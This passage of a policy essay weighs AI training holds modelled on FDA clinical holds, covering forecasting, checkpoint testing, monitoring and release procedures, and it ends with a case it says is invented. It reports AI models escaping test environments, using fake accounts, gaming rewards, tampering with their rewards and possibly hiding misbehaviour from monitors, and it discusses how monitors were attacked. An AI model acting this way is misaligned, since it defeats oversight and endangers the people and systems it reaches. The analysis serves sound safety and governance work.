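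The decision rule also favours a narrow hold. Suppose that checking the test environments took two weeks, cost $100 million and removed 80% of the risk of an incident causing $5 billion of damage. The hold would be worthwhile if the chance of such an incident was above 2.5%. After several break-ins in one summer, the chance of another was probably much higher than that, but the chance of one causing $5 billion of damage is a guess.

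Stopping all of Anthropic's training would have been harder to justify. A model in pretraining can't run programs, so pausing that stage would have cost a great deal and done little to prevent another break-in.

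## What evidence could support a hold, or argue against one?

A regulator considering a training hold would have to judge a model that the developer hasn't finished training, or perhaps hasn't started. FDA reviewers face a similar problem with a drug that nobody has taken, and they have a standard way to limit the danger.

### From a rat to the first human dose

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) sets out the method for trials in healthy adults. The method begins with the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects in animals, compared with animals that didn't get the drug. Suppose this no-harm dose was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats.

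People often can't tolerate as much per kilogram as rats can. Small animals have more body surface for their weight, and toxic doses tend to match better across species when researchers measure them per square metre of surface. The FDA therefore gives each species a factor, its typical weight divided by its surface area, which is 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human. The equivalent human dose is

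50 mg/kg × 6/37 ≈ 8.1 mg/kg

The sponsor then divides by a safety factor, normally 10, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some effects, such as headaches, are hard to detect in animals. The result, 0.81 mg/kg or about 49 mg for a 60 kg adult, is the most anyone should take as a first dose. The method does not cover how quickly researchers may raise the dose afterwards.

A sponsor that has tested several species normally uses the one that gives the lowest human dose. In the FDA's examples, 50 mg/kg in rats and 15 mg/kg in dogs both convert to a human dose of about 8 mg/kg, while 50 mg/kg in monkeys converts to 16 mg/kg. With results from all three, the sponsor could use the monkey figure only if it had good reason to think monkeys were the best guide to how people would respond.

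The method is cruder than it looks. The surface-area rule comes mainly from studies of cancer drugs in 1966 and 1970, and later analyses of the same drugs found that a different formula fitted better. With that formula, a human starting dose calculated from a 250-gram rat would be about 50% higher. The FDA kept the surface-area rule partly because it is more cautious. The agency describes the safety factor of 10 simply as "a historically accepted value".

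Reviewers can use the result anyway, because sponsors calculate it in much the same way and reviewers know its weaknesses. The FDA also has rules on how laboratories must run and record animal safety studies, and its inspectors can check a report against the original data. Experience with earlier drugs shows when a species is a poor guide to harm in people. One class of drugs that act on genetic material, for instance, causes the same dose-limiting harm in monkeys as in people, but not in rodents.

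Reviewers can also ask for a larger safety margin, for example when a drug could cause harm that is irreversible or comes without warning signs, or when it acts on a target that no drug has been tested against in people. Frontier AI training raises similar concerns, since a stolen checkpoint can't be recovered and each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

Even a large safety margin can fail. In 2006, a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, relied on a finding that 50 mg/kg did not harm monkeys. The six volunteers who took the drug received 0.1 mg/kg, 1/160 of the human equivalent of the monkey dose, and all six suffered organ failure, according to the UK government's Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials. The monkeys' immune cells had not reacted to the drug as human cells do.

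### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Nobody has an accepted calculation for turning test results from one AI model into a safe size for the next. The nearest thing is a scaling law. The developer trains a series of small models, measures how badly each one predicts text, and fits a curve such as

L = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computing used in training, and c is the error that would remain no matter how much computing the developer used. The developer estimates a, b and c from the small models and extends the curve to the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final error, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

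Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast, partly because many of them require a long run of successes. Suppose breaking into a network takes 50 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the whole attack about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. A small, steady improvement in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

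Another method is to extend the trend in abilities directly. METR, the research nonprofit that assesses Anthropic, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, with the length doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, models would reach 40 hours in the summer or autumn of 2027.

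They seem to have reached that point much sooner. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR's tests didn't include tasks that long. If either is about right, the older trend was wrong by more than a year.

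Individual experts have also underestimated progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either, but later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

A regulator could respond with a safety factor, as the FDA does. If a developer's recent models had reached dangerous abilities a year earlier than it forecast, its safeguards for the next model should be good enough for the abilities it forecasts a year after that model. A developer whose forecasts had been accurate for several models would have a decent argument against a hold.

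### Testing the checkpoints

Once a run is under way, the developer can test a checkpoint instead of relying on forecasts. Testers give it tools and set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. Experts can also red-team it, which means trying to draw out dangerous behaviour or get past its safeguards.

In a hacking test, a checkpoint's success is stronger evidence for a hold than its failure is against one. A checkpoint that breaks into the test network clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

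The number of test runs also matters. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's July test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the true rate was nine in 43, a tester who ran the scenario only ten times would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no such actions.

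Rarer behaviour is easier to miss. Testers who ran a scenario 43 times would miss something that happens once in 1,000 runs about 96% of the time. If none of the 43 runs showed the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without the behaviour. A developer could do that many runs for tasks that take minutes, but less easily for tasks that take days.

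Unlike drug companies, AI testers can copy a checkpoint as often as they like, repeat a test exactly, and try dangerous tasks without injuring anyone if they seal the environment properly. But models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether that explains why newer Claude models behaved better in the July scenario, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

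Testers are also running out of hard enough tasks. Anthropic's own results, cited by Forecasting AI Futures, show that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to measure its success rate, which could be anywhere from about 9% to 99% on similar tasks.

### What the logs contain

Developers also keep records, sometimes enormous ones, of what their models do in training, in tests and in everyday use by employees. Records of real work show how a model behaves when it has fewer cues that it is being tested.

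After the break-ins it disclosed this summer, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

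The larger search is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare. But the fourth incident, which dated from January, was found partly because an outsider was going to look at the records. A regulator relying on the first search would have had an incomplete count.

The search also depended on one AI system reviewing the work of others. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that developers treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. Its staff had already tested some of these tools. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

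A lack of misbehaviour in the logs should count against a hold only if someone has recently checked that the monitoring works. An evaluator could test it by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitoring catches.

| Evidence | Before a run | During a run | After a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling forecasts | The likely prediction error, and a rough idea of abilities | Whether the model is developing as expected | How accurate the forecast was |
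| Tests on checkpoints | Results from earlier models only | Abilities the model already has | Abilities of the finished model, with time for longer tests |
| Expert red-teaming | Weak points in the practice environment | Ways the checkpoint could escape or cause harm | Ways around the safeguards planned for release |
| Monitoring data | How earlier models behaved | Attempts to cheat or reach outside systems | Behaviour in internal use and after release |

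### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic is probably the closest AI has come to an FDA review of an IND, although METR can't impose a hold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a February report, that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, and it considered a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence. It then prepared a second review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

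METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

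Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This finding would be a poor argument for stopping the models METR assessed, but a good one for holding the next scale-up. A small first dose is fairly safe even if the drug is toxic, so its safety doesn't show that ten times as much would be safe. Similarly, a model too weak to do much damage may have a successor that isn't. Before scaling up, Anthropic would need new evidence that the successor was also too weak, or better evidence that it was aligned or properly contained.

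In November METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

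The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

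METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and the index are both right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The source of the acceleration matters to a regulator because AI's contribution may keep growing as models improve, whereas hiring more researchers gives a more limited boost.

Outsiders who could test only the released models might have missed much of this. Mowshowitz notes that one can read the public models as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

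The strongest evidence is not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. So even a regulator who saw everything might not have reached a firm conclusion.

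In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, even if the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Reviewers deciding on a scale-up would have needed the private statement more than the public one.

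### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have occasionally tested a danger from AI with a randomized trial, as they would test a drug. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps inexperienced people do laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The researchers had published their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

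The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, many people worried about AI models because they scored so well on written biology tests. The result suggests that reviewers should not assume a model with a high score on such a test will make a novice competent at lab work.

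But so few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI on the completion rate was between a drop of nine percentage points and a rise of six, which would nearly double the rate. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

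The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Its participants were novices, so it provides little evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist. The researchers used stand-in tasks because they couldn't ask anyone to make a weapon.

Such a trial would have provided reasonable evidence against holding the models it tested. It is weak evidence about their successors, and a new trial would take too long for a 30-day review. Trials may be more useful for measuring how well cheaper tests predict real help, so that reviewers know how much weight to give a written test of the next model. Drug reviewers learned how far to trust rat studies by comparing their results with those in people across many drugs.

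Randomised trials of AI may also get harder to run. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the software developers in an experiment were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the experiment tended to underestimate its effect. A biology trial could also have trouble recruiting people willing to work without AI.

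### Who sees the evidence, and who may publish it

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it could not veto what they published, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

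The October misalignment review came under older and less generous terms. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't and made no redactions. A March review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had only five redactions, according to METR (2026). METR had much better access for the November assessment, and Anthropic redacted far more. Better access and more redactions probably go together, since a company that lets evaluators see its most valuable secrets will want to keep them out of print.

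OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

| | Drug trial | Frontier AI model |
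|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The sponsor, or laboratories and doctors it pays | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| How standard the methods are | The FDA publishes rules and detailed guidance | Developers choose most of their own tests |
| Who checks it | FDA reviewers and inspectors | Outside evaluators, if the developer has let them in |
| What happens if evidence is missing | The FDA can impose a hold | The evaluator can say so publicly |
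| Who may publish it | Mostly the sponsor, since the FDA keeps INDs confidential | The developer, and evaluators subject to redactions |

Neither drug development nor frontier AI development is very open, but the FDA reviewers who read an IND can also stop the trial. METR read Anthropic's evidence but could only publish a redacted account of it, and Congress, which could pass a law, had not seen the redacted material. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

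If evaluators had to report to a regulator, they could send it their full findings and publish a redacted version later. Officials deciding on a hold could then see information that Anthropic keeps secret from competitors. The evaluators would need good security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

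Evaluators also need some independence from the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, Bot Mutiny reports. A drug sponsor pays for nearly all the evidence in its application, and industry fees partly fund the FDA's reviews. Drug reviewers can tolerate this because they know how the studies should have been done and can demand the data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of AI that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

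A regulator would need many such experts. METR's November assessment, which answered only one question about one company, took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks. Doing the same work within the FDA's 30 days would take six or seven full-time staff.

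## What would a training hold stop, and what would have to be shown to lift it?

When the FDA imposes a hold, it has to identify the studies it is stopping. An AI regulator would need to be at least as precise, because an order to stop developing a model could mean many different things. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities meant, in August 2026, pausing some work on Astra and moving the model into isolated test environments while development continued.

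### From one banned use to a full stop

A regulator would have at least five options.

| What the order stops | What may continue | Closest clinical restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model for AI research | All other use, training and testing | Barring a drug for one disease but allowing it for another |
| Further reinforcement learning | Pretraining, safety research, tests on saved checkpoints, service to users | Limiting how long patients take a drug |
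| Training beyond a cap on computing power or capability | Any work below the cap | Capping the dose |
| The next scale-up | Use and improvement of the current model, small experiments | Stopping new enrolment |
| All training | Service to users, tests on saved checkpoints, security repairs | A full hold |

A ban on using a model for research would suit one that had sped up AI research more than its developer forecast. Customers would notice nothing, and the developer could keep training. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a similar restriction, but it would be automatic.

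The regulator would need to know what employees were doing with the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI system screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible breaches, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. The screening system would have to be hard to fool, and someone would have to confirm that it ran every time.

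If a fault appears when a model runs code, stopping reinforcement learning would be a suitable hold. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests and stay within their instructions, so a hold on all of it could prevent them from correcting the fault.

A hold should usually stop only the risky practice environments. After its July incidents, Anthropic voluntarily paused its riskier environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch escape attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review. After its own pause, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, and a regulator could require the same priority.

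Unlike a maximum dose, a cap on computing power would weaken as training methods improved. When the FDA limited emavusertib to 300 mg twice daily, it could expect 300 mg to have much the same effect the following year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A cap at that level would not have stopped those models. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

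In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on prediction error, which scaling laws forecast and researchers often express as perplexity. Developers would each adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor their models reached a particular milestone. A developer can watch the error fall during a run and stop at the limit, however efficient its methods are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this a much better guide than computing power alone.

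However, prediction error measures only pretraining, as Kaplan notes, and a developer could keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, performance improved over time about 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%).

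Ivanov isn't sure this would hold for the leading closed models. If it did, a two-year cap on perplexity would still allow about a year's worth of normal progress, and probably more, since developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. So a regulator would need to cap test scores as well.

Blocking a developer's next scale-up is like stopping enrolment in a drug trial. The developer keeps its current model and customers, just as patients already on lorigerlimab kept their treatment. It may not start training a larger model whose risks are unknown, but it can use smaller runs to test whether its safeguards work, as OpenAI did in August.

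Research into better methods would continue, though. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. After a six-month hold, the planned run might produce a more capable model than the developer had forecast, so the regulator should require a new forecast before the run starts.

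Stopping all training would make sense if thieves were inside the company's systems, or if the regulator could no longer trust the company's records. Even then, the order would need an exception for repairs. Anthropic had to train a new classifier to get Fable back online in June, and a ban on all training would have prevented that. The regulator could allow the training of small models that only monitor or filter larger ones.

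### What it costs to pause

Stopping a run is technically easy. The developer can resume it from a checkpoint if they have also saved the training software's record of recent adjustments and the run's place in the data. With hourly checkpoints, an immediate stop loses at most an hour of pretraining. Reinforcement learning may lose a little more, because the model could be partway through long tasks.

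Sometimes a developer has to go back further. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this, and changed the practice environments to keep the behavior from recurring.

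The larger expense is idle computing capacity that the developer has bought or reserved. For illustration, suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over a 30-day review. Repeating three days of training would cost $14.4 million.

Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That would pay for one to three idle days in this example.

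A developer can reduce the loss by moving chips to other work, such as answering customers' requests or testing checkpoints, and by reassigning staff. Parekh reports that during its current delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. A partial hold therefore costs much less than leaving the chips idle would, as long as it permits other useful work for them.

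The hold order should also limit how the freed computing capacity is used, because the developer could otherwise use it for a different run with the same fault.

### Checking that the run has stopped

For a domestic hold, the regulator would know the company, the training run and the data centre from the developer's filing. It would have to confirm that the run had stopped and hadn't restarted somewhere else.

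Inspectors could start with the job logs, which record the programs running on each group of chips. These logs already exist, but the developer controls them, so inspectors would want to compare them with someone else's records. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills show how many it used and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable today, though they don't cover data centres that developers own. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but disguise makes it less reliable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite a test of similar software that used the chips' own activity records. It was about 98% accurate, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest workloads when they were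 disguised.

Anthropic and OpenAI also now have embedded evaluators, who could read the logs and question the engineers, although neither company's evaluators enforce government orders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators monitor how a company divides its computing power among activities, which would help reveal a run that had moved. Embedding evaluators has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978, according to Scher.

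The evaluator could also record the hash of the last checkpoint when the run stops. If the hold were lifted, the developer would have to resume from that checkpoint or an approved earlier one. To check that nobody had trained the model further during the hold, inspectors could rerun a short stretch of the resumed training and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses partial re-running as a way to confirm that training followed a stated plan, but describes such methods as generally immature. Verifying a plan soon would probably require letting inspectors read the code.

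Electricity use could provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. In each step of a large training run, the chips use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a regulator that checked every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day. With a full day of readings and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the method still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers tried.

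Nobody has yet shown that a power meter can detect training at a real frontier data centre, and other computing with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. The meter also can't distinguish prohibited training from permitted training, so it would be more useful for enforcing a full stop than a partial hold. It wouldn't find a run that had moved to an unknown site. A utility can see that a customer is drawing 10 megawatts, but hundreds of ordinary data centres draw that much, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

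The most ambitious proposals would build the hold into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". In one version, each chip has an allowance of calculations and shuts down or slows sharply when it runs out. The owner then needs a new licence from an authority, which can refuse it. The paper cites an estimate that a version for existing chips could be built within a year, but a determined owner might tamper with it or forge a licence. Running AI models for customers would also use up a simple allowance, so refusing to renew it could stop far more than training.

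A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises it, but this hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so it would be in wide use around 2032 to 2034 if work began now. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also notes that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's own activity records are not yet available.

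Rival countries that didn't trust any of this could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but then they couldn't run their existing models either. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort. A government that only wanted to stop a known run at an American company could rely on logs, billing records and evaluators, backed by penalties for false records and rewards for whistleblowers.

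### A procedure for release

The release procedure could follow the FDA's fairly closely. The regulator would stop the run with a short explanation, then send a letter listing each deficiency and the evidence behind it. Two weeks would be a better limit for the letter than the FDA's 30 days, because the developer can't do much to fix the problem until it knows what it is. The letter should keep other concerns separate from these deficiencies. Anthropic had to make promises about future models to get Fable back in June, and this rule would have made those promises harder to demand.

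The developer would submit a complete response that answered every item, and the regulator would have 30 days to decide. The regulator could promise a decision within a week when the only question was whether the developer had closed a particular security gap. As with FDA holds, training shouldn't resume just because the regulator missed its deadline. But a late case could go automatically to the appeal panel, so officials couldn't prolong a hold by ignoring the response.

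At the FDA, a division director can both impose and lift a hold. In June a cabinet secretary did both for Fable. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator's officials would deal with the same companies constantly, and a decision to stop one of them could attract a lot of political pressure. It would be safer for a senior career official from outside the original review team to decide whether to lift a hold. Embedded evaluators should supply evidence but not make the decision, because they work alongside the people whose training run is on hold.

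Training should usually resume in stages. Juno's JCAR015 trial shows the danger of restarting on a plausible but untested theory. The regulator could let the developer train for a limited time, require tests on the new checkpoint, and then decide on the next stage.

OpenAI used a version of this in August. It restarted smaller runs first, then resumed its largest run on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place, while still holding back some small experimental runs. OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

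A developer that disagreed with the regulator could appeal to a panel of technical experts, which would decide within two weeks while the run remained stopped. The panel should be able to review the evidence afresh. A later lawsuit would be a poor substitute for that review, because a court would probably defer to the regulator on scientific questions, as Judge Bates did in Vanda's case.

### What a developer can prove

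Some conditions for lifting a hold are easy to check. Inspectors can confirm that a developer has cut the number of accounts with access to the weights, or that its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic made both changes this year. Inspectors can also test whether a developer's monitoring catches planted examples of misbehaviour.

Developers can also correct defective training tasks. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated each only after a fix. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The conditions for lifting a hold should therefore cover how staff respond to warnings as well as whether the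 software produces them.

Showing what caused a model's behaviour is harder, but developers can run experiments that would be unethical with patients. Anthropic suspected that cheating during training had contributed to its summer incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat.

In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its sealed environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that such training can cause severe misbehaviour, although Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause. Juno could not ethically have run a similar test of its theory about fludarabine, because that would have meant giving the drug to more patients to see whether they died.

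A regulator can also set a limit on how often a model misbehaves in a test. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results would support a partial release, but a model that behaves well in one set of tests may misbehave elsewhere.

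No developer can yet prove that a frontier model is aligned. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as this summer's, and it calls the subject "unsettled science". If lifting a hold required proof of alignment, a developer could do everything possible and still be unable to resume training.

It seems fair to call a training hold a ban if no result the developer could produce would end it. A long hold isn't necessarily a ban. The one on fedratinib lasted almost four years, and the drug was later approved. The FDA asks a sponsor to show that the next trial's risks are reasonable, not that the drug is harmless. A regulator could similarly ask an AI developer for evidence that the next stage of training is acceptably safe. If the regulator can't name any result it would accept, it should say so and leave the decision to Congress.

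Pachocki's proposed limits are a borderline case. They depend on progress in understanding and monitoring models. If developers can define milestones for that progress and continue the research needed to reach them, the limits could work as a long hold, even though nobody can meet the milestones today. If the milestones stay vague, the limits would be either a ban or a formality, depending on who interprets the milestones.

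Some people want a temporary ban. Scher works from a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely, and would prohibit some research in the meantime. Amodei opposes a general pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lawmakers should settle that disagreement openly, rather than have an official settle it by putting an impossible condition in a letter to one company.

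The law could guard against this by requiring a review of any hold that lasted a year. The regulator would have to replace conditions that nobody could meet, narrow the hold, or ask Congress for a longer prohibition.

### An invented case: Northfield's N-5

This case is invented, including the company, its models and all the numbers. Suppose Congress has created the powers described above. In early 2028 a developer called Northfield is training a model, N-5, by reinforcement learning on 60,000 chips.

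On 2 March, Northfield's monitoring shows that N-5 has left its practice environment and looked up a task's answer on an outside server. Staff search the logs and find 14 earlier attempts that the monitoring missed. The embedded evaluator tells the regulator that evening.

The next day the regulator telephones Northfield and orders a partial hold. Northfield must stop all training in which N-5 runs code, and it may not begin pretraining a larger successor, N-6. It may keep serving its older models, test N-5's checkpoints in sealed environments, and continue safety research and security repairs.

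Engineers save a checkpoint and give the evaluator its hash. They move 40,000 chips to permitted work. The other 20,000 sit idle, which costs just under $1 million a day at $2 per chip per hour. The evaluator checks the job logs daily against the data centre's power readings.

On 17 March the regulator sends a letter listing four deficiencies. N-5 had a route to the internet, the monitoring missed most of N-5's attempts to leave, Northfield can't explain the behaviour, and it hasn't shown that N-6 will be aligned.

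Northfield replies on 3 April. It has closed the route and improved the monitoring, and it blames 120 defective tasks that N-5 could complete only by cheating. It proposes to delete those tasks and resume training. A week later the regulator rejects the response as incomplete because Northfield hasn't tested its explanation.

Northfield then trains two copies of the model from a checkpoint saved before the first attempt, one with the defective tasks and one without. Both are trained in sealed environments, and the regulator has approved the work as safety research. In 1,000 tests each, the copy trained with the defective tasks tries to leave its environment 62 times and the other copy nine times. The defective tasks explain most of the behaviour but not all of it. The evaluator also plants 200 examples of misbehaviour in the logs, and the improved monitoring catches 188.

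If real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, the chance that N-5 makes an attempt on a given task and nobody notices is

0.9% × 6% = 0.054%

or about one task in 1,850. That sounds small, but N-5 has 100,000 tasks left in its training, so Northfield should expect to miss about 54 attempts. The regulator therefore gives more weight to the sealed environments, which its own inspectors have spent a week trying to break out of.

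Northfield sends a complete response on 8 May, and on 26 May the regulator grants a partial release. N-5 may resume from the earlier checkpoint, without the defective tasks, for two weeks. The hold on N-6 stays in place because Northfield still can't explain the remaining attempts.

During those two weeks Northfield also trains N-5 to stop and report when it finds a way out. On 9 June the evaluators finish 3,000 tests of the new checkpoint and see two attempts. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of attempts is below about 0.24%. The regulator had set a limit of 0.5% for this stage, so N-5 may finish its training.

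Northfield appeals the fourth deficiency, arguing that nobody can prove how a model that doesn't exist will behave. On 26 June the panel agrees and replaces that deficiency with two conditions. Northfield must secure its weights to a published standard before it starts pretraining N-6, and it must show that the finished N-5 tries to leave its environment less than once in 1,000 tasks.

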